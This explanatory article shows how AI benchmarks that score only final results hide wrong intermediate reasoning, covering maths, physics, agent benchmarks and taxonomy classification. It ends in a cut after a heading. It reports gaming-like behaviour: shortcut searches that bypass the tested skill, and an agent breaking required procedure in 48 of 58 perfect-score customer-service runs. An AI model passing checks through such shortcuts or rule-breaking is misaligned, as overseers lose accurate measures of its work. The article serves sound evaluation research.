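# How often correct final results hide wrong intermediate reasoning in AI evaluation

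## What a score for the final result leaves out

Most tests of AI systems score only the final result. For a mathematics problem, a grader compares the final answer with an answer key. For an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools), a program compares the database the agent worked on with the state it should be in. Neither checks how the system got there. A correct result is often a sign of sound work, but a system can make mistakes along the way and still reach one. Researchers' estimates of how often this happens range from a few percent to more than three quarters. Part of that range reflects real differences, and a good part comes from studies counting different things.

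A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4. Striking out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2. The rule is invalid and works on 16/64 by coincidence. Weisstein's MathWorld entry *Anomalous Cancellation* lists every proper fraction with a two-digit numerator and denominator on which it works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. There are 360 such fractions that contain no zeros and have a numerator ending in the digit that starts the denominator, so a pupil who applied the rule to all of them would score about 1%. On a test of only the four where it works, the same pupil would score 100%, and a teacher who marked only the answers would approve a method that is wrong.

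People also miss wrong reasoning when the result is correct. In a foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who once cancelled the sixes in 16/64 in front of a class of engineering students and got the correct answer, 1/4. None of the students commented for more than a minute and a half.

### Outcome, process and gated scores

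An outcome score depends only on the end result, such as the final answer or the final state of a database. A process score depends on the intermediate judgments that led there. An intermediate judgment is anything the system decides, states or does on the way to the result that somebody can check separately, such as striking out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, or telling a customer that a ticket is refundable.

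A gated score joins the two. It gives credit only if the result is right and every required check on the process passes. Let R be 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, and let each c be 1 for a passed check and 0 for a failed one. Then

gated score = R × c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

and a single zero wipes out the credit. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, build one for customer-service agents by multiplying task success by six checks, among them whether the agent obeyed company policy and whether it reported data faithfully. They concede that a gate of this kind treats every violation as equally disqualifying, however small.

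On mathematics problems, Pass@K measures the probability that at least one of K sampled attempts reaches the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) are correct.

CoT-Pass@K uses a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to check the reasoning, so the score is only as reliable as the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and left the final answer alone. Three judges approved 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. With judges like these, CoT-Pass@K moves closer to a score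 for the final answer alone, which it was meant to correct.

### The hidden-error share

The hidden-error share is the fraction of outputs with at least one wrong intermediate judgment among those whose result the test marks right, or P(some step wrong | result right). An invented batch of 100 outputs shows why the condition "result right" matters.

| | No wrong step | At least one wrong step | Total |
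|---|---|---|---|
| Right result | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong result | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

The two outputs with no wrong step and a wrong result might have been cut off before stating an answer. The outcome score is 60% and the gated score is 45%. The hidden-error share is 15 of the 60 outputs with correct results, or 25%, which is also the fraction of the outcome score that the gate removes. Dividing the same 15 by all 100 outputs gives 15%, and counting every output with a wrong step, whatever its result, gives 53%.

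Published figures differ in whether they are shares of correct answers or of all outputs. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) graded 237 model-written solutions to hard physics questions. Of these, 130 were correct with no false steps, 24 were correct but contained a false step, and 83 were wrong. Hidden errors therefore affected 24 of the 154 correct solutions, about 16%, but only about 10% of all solutions. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported 80.1% answer accuracy and 39.7% sound reasoning, both as shares of all 146 outputs. Among the 117 correct answers, 49.6% had sound reasoning, so the hidden-error share was about 50%, not the 60% found by subtracting 39.7 from 100.

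Sometimes invalid reasoning is much less common among correct outputs than among all outputs. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for invalid shortcuts. In GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model included as a weak reference, the paper's detector flagged 60.4% of all outputs but 44.1% of the correct ones, because most of the model's shortcuts led to wrong answers. The paper's most quotable figures, a rise from 2.2% on easy problems to 37.4% on the hardest, are shares of all outputs.

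The terminology is also confusing. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures the hidden-error share but calls it the false positive rate. In ordinary statistics, that term would mean the fraction of flawed outputs that end in a right result, which in the table above is 15 of 53, or 28%. Other papers report the complement, the share of right answers with correct reasoning. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) does this for olympiad problems. The paper that introduced CoT-Pass@K does too, but it calculates the share for each question and then averages over questions, so a question with one right answer in fifty attempts counts as much as a question with fifty.

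### Four things that studies call wrong

The numerator varies even more than the denominator. Yeadon and colleagues count false or invalid steps, meaning false claims about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. Under their rules, a model that applies conservation of energy incorrectly has made an error even if it later abandons the approach, but abandoning a correct application is not an error. They also don't count a plausible claim as an error just because it lacks a proof.

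Guo and colleagues would give that last one a failing grade. Their graders, mathematics graduate students with long competition experience, also marked down logical gaps and unjustified conclusions. A model that works out a few small cases, spots a pattern and states the general formula may have said nothing false, but it has not shown that the formula holds.

Ren and colleagues look instead for shortcuts around the skill that a problem is meant to test. In one of their cases, the task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because a numerical search replaced the intended number theory. That label is debatable, because a whole number has only one prime factorization,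 so a match does settle the answer. The objection can only be that the problem was meant to test something other than the ability to search. Whether an output counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the examiner meant to test, while a false equation is wrong whatever the examiner intended.

A score for the final result also misses broken rules of procedure, the usual concern with agents. An agent can leave a database in the correct state without first asking the customer for the confirmation that company policy requires, even if it never believes or says anything untrue. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect outcome score on a customer-service benchmark, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them.

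The rates of 16% for false steps in physics, 50% for unsound reasoning in competition mathematics and 83% for broken procedure in customer service cannot be pooled, because they measure different kinds of failure. Even within one category, the rate can depend heavily on which errors are counted. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research, does not fail an otherwise complete answer for an intermediate error that the model explicitly corrects. Yeadon and colleagues do count such errors. They later sorted their 24 cases: eight errors were in an exploratory branch or were repaired before the conclusion, seven concerned side claims, seven were numerical or algebraic slips that happened not to change the requested answer, and only two undermined the argument for the answer. For the same solutions, excluding the first eight lowers the hidden-error share from 16% to about 10%, and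 counting only the last two lowers it to 1.3%.

### What there is to inspect

To find a wrong step, a grader needs a record of steps, and studies use three sorts of record that support different conclusions.

The intermediate work that a final score leaves out is most often written reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer. Yeadon and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that this text may differ from the computation that produced the answer. A model could write a false line that played no part in reaching its answer, or a correct derivation for an answer it remembered. In their study, they told the models to number their steps and box the answer, so the graders were marking something close to an exam script.

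Another approach is to ask the sub-questions separately. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) did this for models that identify what is in an image. They wrote about a million multiple-choice questions, each about one level of a classification, such as "anemone fish" or "vertebrate". The most specific label is the leaf, and the broader ones are its ancestors. Their main measure is a gated score that credits an image only if the model gets every level right, so the score cannot exceed accuracy on the leaf. A model that gets "anemone fish" right and "vertebrate" wrong has given inconsistent answers, but it may not have used the second answer to reach the first, so the mistake does not show that it reached the leaf by faulty reasoning.

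An agent's actions are recorded in a log, usually called a trajectory, which contains every message, every call to a software tool, and everything the tools returned. Cao and colleagues use this log to compare what the agent told the customer with what the database returned, and what it claimed to have done with what it did. There is little doubt about whether an agent issued a refund, since the log would include the call. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an audit of behavior cannot detect an agent that reaches the correct action through a bad inference.

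### Wrong routes and weak checks

All of this assumes that the result is right, but sometimes it is wrong and the check is too weak to catch it. Such a check lacks what Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call outcome validity, which means that a pass should show that the task succeeded. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent repairs bugs in real software and tests check whether the repair works. The tests miss some edge cases, so an incorrect repair can pass. Better tests would fix that problem, but they would not expose the pupil who cancels sixes, because 1/4 is the right answer to 16/64.

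Answer keys can also be flawed. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and judged the official answer incorrect or physically defective in 16. A model that derives the correct result for such a question is marked wrong, while one that reproduces the flawed answer gets credit.

Zhu and colleagues describe a borderline case. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench includes impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The correct response is to leave the database unchanged, which an agent that returns nothing also does. This agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. It had never read the fare rules, but a stricter comparison of databases would not have caught it on the impossible requests, because its end state was correct. Zhu and colleagues treat this as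 a failure of the task, which they say lacks task validity, since an agent should be able to succeed only if it has the ability being tested.

### Why outcome scores dominate

Researchers already know about these limitations. Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome feedback in 2022, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* examined models that grade each step in 2023. Outcome scoring persists because it takes few resources, is easy to automate, and is much more objective than grading each step.

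The physics study shows that judging a final answer is more objective than judging the reasoning behind it. Yeadon and colleagues had two independent sets of labels, one from physicists and one from a debate between language models. The two sets agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions that both covered. They agreed on whether the solution contained any error for 79.3%, and when both marked a first wrong step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time. Comparing a solution line by line with a reference solution does not solve this problem. Xia and colleagues point out that many different routes lead to the same answer, so any one of them is an unreliable template.

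Checking the reasoning also takes much more work than checking the final answer. Ren and colleagues could check final answers with a simple rule that accepts numbers within 5% of the reference, but they needed 21 annotators with doctoral expertise in mathematics, physics or chemistry to label the reasoning in 300 solutions. Yeadon and colleagues ran short of resources after their physicists had covered 174 of the 237 solutions.

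The same economic pressures affect training. A reward model scores outputs or picks the better of two, often after learning from human preferences. Developers use it to train other models or to choose among their outputs. Testers usually check only whether the reward model preferred the right output, which is also an outcome score.

When answers can be checked, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't need a reward model. The model being trained attempts many problems and, as *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes the method, earns a reward when its output passes a check by an external tool. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If the tool checks only the final answer, an attempt that reaches the correct answer through a false step earns the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

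## How a wrong step can end in a right result

A result can be right despite a wrong step in two ways. It may depend on the step and come out right anyway, or it may not depend on the step at all.

### Errors that feed into the answer

The simplest way is to guess when there are few possible answers. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and a quarter of the time on a question with four options. The guess may come with a full argument. In one of their physics questions, Yeadon and colleagues asked a model, among other things, whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down", which is right because the added mass lowers the frequency, but it argued from the amplitude, which is a different quantity.

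A coarse question can hide a wrong step, much as a short list of options can. Another problem in the same study asked how many characteristic values of a model with extra dimensions lie below 14. The language model wrongly argued that two of them are equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both lie below 14, so the count was still right. The error would have mattered if the question had asked for the values.

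A model can also remember a candidate answer or find one by search, then check it. Asked for the smallest whole number above 1 that leaves remainder 1 on division by 2, by 3 and by 4, a model might propose 13 and confirm all three remainders. But 25 passes the same three checks, so they don't establish that 13 is the smallest. Ren and colleagues accept candidate testing when the check is conclusive or the search covers every case, and call it a shortcut when the model never rules out the other candidates. Of the shortcuts they found in physics, 66% involved guessing a formula, while 60% of those in chemistry involved guessing the answer itself. In one solution, the model wrote that it was gambling on having overlooked a small answer, then picked a number and tested it.

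Giving a model the right answer does not guarantee that its steps will be right. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer in the prompt and asked four models to reason through 125 problems from each of four datasets. Reasoning quality scores improved consistently on only one dataset.

Two errors can also cancel. In a problem about a quantum theory built from two parts, one model that Yeadon and colleagues tested used a wrong formula in each part. The mistake multiplied both parts by the same factor, either +1 or −1. Multiplying the parts together squared that factor, giving +1, so the final expression was correct. In a problem with only one such part, the same mistake could have flipped the sign of the result.

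### Errors that drop out before the answer

A model that works by trial and error makes mistakes in attempts it later drops. Suppose it tries to solve a geometry problem with coordinates, gets a sign wrong, finds the algebra unmanageable and switches to similar triangles. The sign error remains in the written reasoning, but the final argument doesn't use it. *ARBOR* (2026), a study of failures in long written reasoning, reports that dropping an unfinished attempt usually makes the output longer but doesn't prevent a right answer. Depending on the task, the model went back to the abandoned attempt in 20% to 70% of cases, and in the rest it usually found another path.

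Sometimes the model corrects an error before it answers. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model counts the hydrogen atoms in sulfuric acid and calcium hydroxide, gets 2 + 2 × 2 = 6, then recounts and gets 4. The paper studied reasoning models, which write long working with false starts and corrections before they answer. These models checked individual steps about 19 times per solution and a finished answer 6 times. When a model explicitly corrected a step, 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements were sound, so the corrections helped, but some were wrong.

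A finished solution can also contain an uncorrected error that does not affect the answer. One of Yeadon and colleagues' problems asked for the amplitude of a wave after it passes through a slab whose properties change with time. The model described the wave's phase incorrectly, but the amplitude did not depend on it. The mistake would still matter to a reader who reused the whole solution.

### The arithmetic of hidden errors

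Call reasoning sound if it contains no wrong step. Let s be the chance that a model's reasoning on a problem is sound, and suppose that sound reasoning always gives the right result. Let g be the chance that unsound reasoning scores right anyway, by any of the routes above. Sound reasoning then produces a right result with probability s, and unsound reasoning produces one with probability (1 − s)g. The hidden-error share, H, is the unsound part divided by the total:

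H = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression from Bayes' theorem for developers who collect a model's passing answers as training data.

| s | g | Right results | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 60% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 28% | 29% |

The first three rows differ only in the number of possible answers. A blind choice between two options gives g = 0.5, four options give 0.25, and a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 gives 0.001. The last row describes a harder problem, on which the model rarely reasons soundly.

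Dividing H by 1 − H gives a simpler form:

H / (1 − H) = g × (1 − s) / s

The odds that a right result hides an error equal the odds that the reasoning was unsound, multiplied by g. Small answer spaces raise H because they raise g, and doubling g doubles the odds of a hidden error. This makes a pairwise choice a much weaker test of reasoning than an open mathematics problem. Hard problems also raise H, because they lower s. When s falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the odds of unsound reasoning rise sixfold, from 2:3 to 4:1. If g is 0.1, H rises from 6% to 29%.

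Testers can lower g by asking the same question several times and giving credit only for consistent success. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) calculates that a random guesser facing five options has about a one in ten million chance of getting ten out of ten. This works against guesses because they vary from trial to trial, but it doesn't catch a pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64, since that pupil writes 1/4 every time.

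Rao and colleagues tested the prediction about difficulty by sampling up to eight answers per problem from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Three mathematicians with doctorates then re-marked answers that had passed an automatic check, 100 at each of three levels of difficulty. The level depended on how many attempts the model took to produce both a pass and a failure. The mathematicians rejected 28% of the passing answers on the easiest problems, 35% on the middle group and 49% on the hardest. Two model judges rejected far fewer, but their rates also rose with difficulty, from 12% to 24% for one and from 7% to 13% for the other. Ren and colleagues' finding that shortcuts become more common on harder benchmarks is consistent with these results.

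The 28% also gives a rough estimate of g. On the easiest problems, exactly one of the first two attempts passed. If the pass rate is one half, sound answers make up 0.36 of all attempts and unsound answers that pass make up 0.14, so g is 0.14 / 0.64, or about 22%. Blind guesses at open mathematics problems are almost never right, so most of these unsound passes probably come from flawed work that still leads to the answer, or from a faulty check. In one of the paper's case studies, the check is faulty because the question asks for two values and the answer key lists only one.

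Like the hidden-error share, g (the share of solutions with a wrong step that were still scored as correct) depends on what counts as a wrong step. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rules, 107 of their physics solutions contained an error and 24 of those were scored as correct, so g is 22%. If we count only errors that undermine the argument for the answer, 85 solutions were unsound and two of those were scored as correct, so g is about 2%.

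### Where the assumptions fail

Rao and colleagues treat g as constant, like a student who guesses the same way on every question beyond their knowledge. Under that assumption, the formula works for a whole test with the average s. Real tests mix formats and difficulties. If half the questions are easy and open-ended (s = 0.9, g = 0.001) and half are hard with two options (s = 0.3, g = 0.5), s averages 0.6 and g about 0.25, so the formula gives 14%. The true share is 23%, because unsound reasoning is concentrated on the questions where it is most likely to produce a correct answer.

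Sound reasoning can also score wrong. The answer key may be faulty, or the model may run out of space before it states its answer. Let b be the chance that sound reasoning scores right. The general formula, which *Odds Law* (2026) derives for any imperfect check, is then

H = (1 − s)g / (sb + (1 − s)g)

With s = 0.6 and g = 0.25, lowering b from 1 to 0.8 raises H from 14% to 17%, because the right results include fewer sound solutions but the same number of hidden errors. *ARBOR* documents a related loss: between a sixth and a third of failing attempts contained a complete correct solution that the model then abandoned. Most of these attempts gave a wrong answer or ran out of budget. Abandoning a correct solution is itself a mistake, so these attempts are not pure cases of sound reasoning that scored wrong.

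### How many errors reach the answer

The formula treats all unsound reasoning alike, whether or not the answer depends on the wrong step. Lee and colleagues tried to tell these two cases apart by mapping which steps depend on which. They collected 1,260 pieces of written reasoning from five open models on AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (science questions with four options) and a set of debate topics. Google's Gemini models split each text into steps about a sentence long and listed the earlier steps each one depended on. For the mathematics and science problems, a Gemini model also judged whether each reasoning step was valid. An error is unused if no chain of steps leads from it to a stated answer.

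In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of errors did not connect to the final answer, 6.0% connected to a right answer and 14.4% connected to a wrong one. Lee and colleagues also report that 32.8% of connected errors led to a right answer, although 6.0 out of 20.4 is only 29%. Their full table shows that the figures differ because each published percentage is a plain average over six pairs of model and dataset, and an average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages. These averages give equal weight to a pair with 61 errors and a pair with 3,398. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 82.8% not connected to the final answer, 6.0% connected to a right answer and 11.2% connected to a wrong one, so about 35% of connected errors ended in a right answer.

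The same table can be used to test whether the answer space matters, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Across all five models, 17% of connected errors on AIME ended in a right answer (25 of 145), compared with 33% on GPQA (616 of 1,888). The gap is in the expected direction, but most of it comes from the two non-reasoning models, whose shares were 4% on AIME (3 of 75) and 27% on GPQA (149 of 555). The shares for the reasoning models differ little, at 31% and 35%. These models may be recovering from connected errors later in the text, which would help them even where a lucky guess is nearly impossible.

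The finding that most errors go unused is more reliable than the split of the remaining errors between right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis of one model's AIME solutions with GPT-5.1 as the annotator, and the unused share barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. The share connected to a right answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the share connected to a wrong one fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. They also checked 153 flagged errors by hand and found that 30 were not errors. If the judge wrongly flags a sound step that leads to a right answer, that step looks like a harmless error, so false flags could account for much, perhaps all, of the 6.0%.

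These percentages are fractions of errors, so none of them is a hidden-error share. A single solution can contain many errors. The model with 3,398 errors made them in 198 solutions, about 17 per solution. A model could have a very high unused share and still have a hidden error in nearly every right answer.

Lee and colleagues also read 30 of the unused errors to see why the model had not used them. In 12 cases the model had switched to another strategy, in 10 it had corrected the step, and in three it had rejected the assumption the step rested on. Two of the errors were irrelevant facts. In the remaining three cases, the model had used the error, but the annotation had missed the link.

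### Should an unused error count?

On one view, an error counts against a solution only if it is part of the argument for the result, and any other error is scratch work. This distinction matters more in long solutions. One of the reasoning models wrote about 450 steps per AIME problem. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 99% of solutions would contain a wrong step, and the share of correct results with hidden errors would mostly measure how much a model writes. Counting every error would also penalize models that show their false starts. Lee and colleagues add that discarding every solution that contains an error will throw away many good ones.

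One reason to count errors that didn't affect the final answer is that it is hard to tell which errors did. Yeadon and colleagues record the first false step, whatever its effect, to avoid a second and less reliable judgment about what caused the answer. Mapping the links between steps in the written argument doesn't resolve this difficulty either. Lee and colleagues compared their map with a causal measure, which hides one step from the model and records how much the model's predictions for a later step change. The measure predicted the map's links little better than picking the nearest earlier steps did.

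An error may also do damage before the model abandons it, for instance if faulty algebra leads the model to reject the better approach. Repairs can also leave the underlying error in place. *FoE* (2026), a study of how errors spread through long solutions, found that new errors tended to follow when researchers corrected a later error but not the earlier one that caused it. Correcting the earlier error greatly reduced the number of new ones.

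A better way to sort wrong steps is by whether the model withdrew them. A model that writes 6, recounts and writes 4 no longer claims 6, so a grader who counts the 6 as an error is grading a draft rather than the finished solution. The false statement about the wave's phase remains in the finished solution, with nothing to warn the reader. Graders can ignore it if they are testing whether the argument supports the answer, but they have to count it if they are testing whether people can rely on the text.

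## Classification in label hierarchies

Wrong intermediate steps are easier to count when each step has a known correct answer, as it does when labels form a tree. Biological classification, for example, divides a few broad groups into classes, orders, families, genera and finally species. Each label belongs to exactly one label on the level above, so the species determines every broader label. A Norway spruce, for instance, is always a spruce, a conifer and a plant.

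A system can get the most specific label in such a tree (the leaf) right and a broader one wrong. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognizes a toyon, a Californian shrub, but gets its order, family or genus wrong. A system can also get the broad label right and the specific one wrong or missing, for instance by calling a Norway spruce a Scots pine, or just a conifer. A test that scores only the leaf doesn't detect the first kind of error. It detects the second, but gives "conifer" a zero, the same score as an unrelated label such as "goldfish".

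### Leaf accuracy and hierarchical consistency

Take a test of N images in which image i has labels on Lᵢ levels, the last of them the leaf. Let c(i, j) be 1 if the model gives the right label for image i on level j, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

leaf accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ c(i, Lᵢ)

HCA = (1/N) × Σᵢ [c(i, 1) × c(i, 2) × … × c(i, Lᵢ)]

HCA stands for hierarchical consistent accuracy, a gated score with the ancestors as its checks. The leaf is one of the factors in each product, so leaf accuracy is an upper bound on HCA. The difference between them is the fraction of images with a right leaf and at least one wrong ancestor, which gives the hidden-error share directly:

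H = (leaf accuracy − HCA) / leaf accuracy = 1 − HCA / leaf accuracy

Tan and colleagues report both scores for 15 models on six taxonomies built from four image datasets. Each question offers four labels from the same level of the taxonomy. To make the wrong labels tempting, they chose the three that scored highest on SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image.

The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the only proprietary model in the study, and for BioCLIP2, a specialist model trained on biological images. BioCLIP2 scores each of the four labels against the image, and the best match counts as its answer. The values of H follow from the published scores.

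| Test set | Levels | GPT-4o leaf | GPT-4o HCA | GPT-4o H | BioCLIP2 leaf | BioCLIP2 HCA | BioCLIP2 H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 birds | 4 | 87.25% | 81.96% | 6% | 92.94% | 55.80% | 40% |
| ImageNet animals | up to 11 | 85.50% | 67.69% | 21% | 72.57% | 8.34% | 89% |
| iNaturalist animals | 6 | 63.79% | 42.95% | 33% | 95.94% | 41.84% | 56% |
| Food-101 dishes | 4 | 95.67% | 55.60% | 42% | 75.89% | 14.10% | 81% |
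| iNaturalist plants | 6 | 62.95% | 35.53% | 44% | 95.26% | 37.91% | 60% |
| ImageNet artifacts | up to 7 | 86.05% | 27.57% | 68% | 55.47% | 1.38% | 98% |

Leaf accuracy poorly predicts whether the rest of the path is correct. GPT-4o has almost the same leaf accuracy on birds and artifacts, but its hidden-error share is 6% on birds and 68% on artifacts. On plants, BioCLIP2 leads GPT-4o by 32 points in leaf accuracy but by only 2 in HCA. Larger models do somewhat better. Among the open Qwen2.5-VL models, the hidden-error share on plants falls from 58% with 7 billion parameters to 40% with 72 billion. These are all older models.

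### Where the wrong ancestors come from

An open model of this kind has a visual encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers, a projector that converts those into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. Tan and colleagues looked for where Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses the information it needs. They trained linear classifiers, one per level of the hierarchy, on the numbers from the encoder, the projector and the language model's last layer. The classifiers did about equally well at all three points, and beat the full model on both leaf accuracy and HCA. They had the advantage of training on labelled images from the same datasets, but they could not have identified the ancestors if the information had been lost before those points.

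The researchers then replaced the image with the name of the leaf, asking, for example, which class an anemone fish belongs to. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got every ancestor right for only 64% of the plants. Tan and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck in open systems, since it makes these mistakes even when given the species' name. As further support, they report that a model's text-only HCA correlates strongly with its image HCA divided by leaf accuracy, a ratio equal to 1 − H. Each of those correlations rests on five test sets, so it is weaker evidence than the text-only scores.

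They exempt GPT-4o from this conclusion, with good reason. It got all the ancestors right 97% of the time when given a plant's name, but when given a picture, it got at least one ancestor wrong in 44% of the cases where it chose the right species. A newer version of GPT-4o answered the text questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The model seems to have learned the taxonomy but to make little use of it when classifying pictures.

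Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction between having such knowledge and using it in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. They compared seven language models with versions of the same models that had been further trained on images. Most pairs did about equally well when asked directly whether a cat is an animal. The image-trained version was usually better when a question about a described scene relied on that fact without asking about it, even though both versions received only text.

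Tan and colleagues found that telling the models to think step by step made little difference. Putting the complete bird taxonomy into the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's HCA from 44% to 33% and also reduced its leaf accuracy.

### What the gap is made of

Each level had its own question, so the 44% for plants measures only how often GPT-4o's separate answers disagreed with the tree when it had the species right. It is not the share of correct identifications that the model reached through wrong reasoning.

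Some of the right leaves are also lucky. A blind guesser would get 25% of the leaves and, on a six-level tree, about 0.02% of the complete paths, for a hidden-error share of 99.9%. To see how much luck could matter, suppose that a model recognizes a fraction k of the species and picks blindly among the four options for the rest:

leaf accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

For GPT-4o on plants, this gives k = 51%, which leaves lucky leaves on about 12% of all images. The leaf is right but an ancestor is wrong on 27% of all images. If every lucky leaf came with a wrong ancestor, luck would account for 45% of the gap. The same calculation gives up to 81% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plants, but only 8% for GPT-4o on artifacts. A lucky leaf with wrong ancestors is still a hidden error, but it means the model never recognized the plant, which is a different fault from recognizing it and then misplacing it in the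 hierarchy.

With small models, lucky guesses could explain nearly all of the gap between leaf accuracy and HCA. He, Tan and Peng (2026), in *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, report a leaf accuracy of 30.16% and an HCA of 6.46% for Qwen3-VL-2B on plants. The hidden-error share is 79%, and blind guessing could produce 98% of the gap. They then trained the model with rewards for correct answers and aligned its internal representations with those of BioCLIP2. HCA nearly doubled to 12.78%, while leaf accuracy rose by only 2.5 points. The improvement was therefore mostly in the ancestor labels, and leaf accuracy alone would have shown little of it.

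Which wrong options the model is offered matters as much as how many. Tan and colleagues repeated part of the test with randomly chosen distractors. On the plants, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's leaf accuracy rose from 42% to 94% and its HCA from 18% to 70%, so the hidden-error share fell from 58% to 25%. On the birds, the share fell from 33% to 15%. They reasonably defend the harder version on the grounds that users are more likely to be choosing between closely related things. But the share fell by more than half with the same model, images and taxonomy. On the plants, it fell only because right leaves became much more common, since about 24% of all images had a right leaf and a wrong ancestor in both versions.

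Li and colleagues left the ImageNet sets out of their tests because many questions have more than one defensible answer. One question shows a desktop computer and includes "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment" among the options, but only "machine" is marked correct. SigLIP chose the distractors, and nobody checked them afterwards. Tan and colleagues had tried to clean up the label tree beforehand, for instance where it listed "instrument" and "musical instrument" side by side. They acknowledge that its middle levels are vague and that many artifact pictures show several objects, so a model may classify the wrong one.

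The text-only results suggest that the labels cause most of the errors on artifacts. Even when told the name of the object, GPT-4o found the complete path for 42% of artifacts. The open models that Tan and colleagues tested in this way, up to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, scored between 29% and 42%. On plants, the open models scored between 28% and 88%, and GPT-4o reached 97%. Better models level off at about 42% on artifacts but come close to perfect on plants, which suggests that the artifact questions are flawed. The 68% for artifacts is therefore a poor measure of how often GPT-4o is wrong, and the results for animals and plants deserve more weight.

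HCA also penalizes one wrong answer across six levels as much as five. Qin and colleagues say full-path consistency may be "overly strict" and also report conditional accuracy, which is the fraction of ancestor questions the model answers correctly among items whose leaf question it got right. If a model gets the leaf right for a bird but misses one of its five ancestors, it scores 0 on HCA and 0.8 on conditional accuracy for that bird.

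### Supplying the leaf first

Li and colleagues ran an experiment that used neither four answer options nor separate questions. They trained a model to write out a plant's whole classification from its image. When it named the right species, the complete path was right 79.14% of the time, so about 21% of its correct species answers hid an error elsewhere in the path. Luck can have contributed very little to the correct species answers, because the model was given no options and there were thousands of possible species. They then trained it to do the same task with the correct species supplied along with the image, and 99.52% of its paths for the same images were right.

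The model could already identify the species in all of these images, so the difference was that it had the species available when it filled in the other levels. Almost all of its errors at those levels came from working out the labels from the image when it could have derived them from the species. In related experiments by the same researchers, the model lists the levels from kingdom down to species. If it did so here too, it sometimes wrote a wrong family and then named the correct species, which belongs to a different family. The wrong label would then have come before the right one without leading to it, like the abandoned attempts in long mathematical solutions.

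The result applies to a model that has learned the taxonomy. Before training on it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed at least one ancestor for 36% of plants even when given the plant's name, so a correct leaf label would not have guaranteed correct ancestors.

Li and colleagues applied this lesson in VL-Taxon, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B that first names the species and then answers the question given that name. On the plant test, the hidden-error share was 56% for the original model, 30% for the fine-tuned model without the first stage, and 15% for the full system.

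A simpler remedy is to ask only for the leaf and let a program look up the higher levels. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) score BioCLIP2 this way in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, deriving all the levels from its prediction. A right species then can't come with a wrong family, so H is zero by construction. BioCLIP2's 60% on plants therefore comes largely from asking it about every level separately, and a user who looked up the higher levels in a copy of the taxonomy would avoid those errors. The drawback is that when the leaf is wrong, the levels derived from it may be wrong too. In Rayeed and colleagues' test, BioCLIP2 got the scientific name right for 54% of images and the phylum for 93%, so most of its wrong names were at least in the right phylum.

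### Right broad label, wrong or missing leaf

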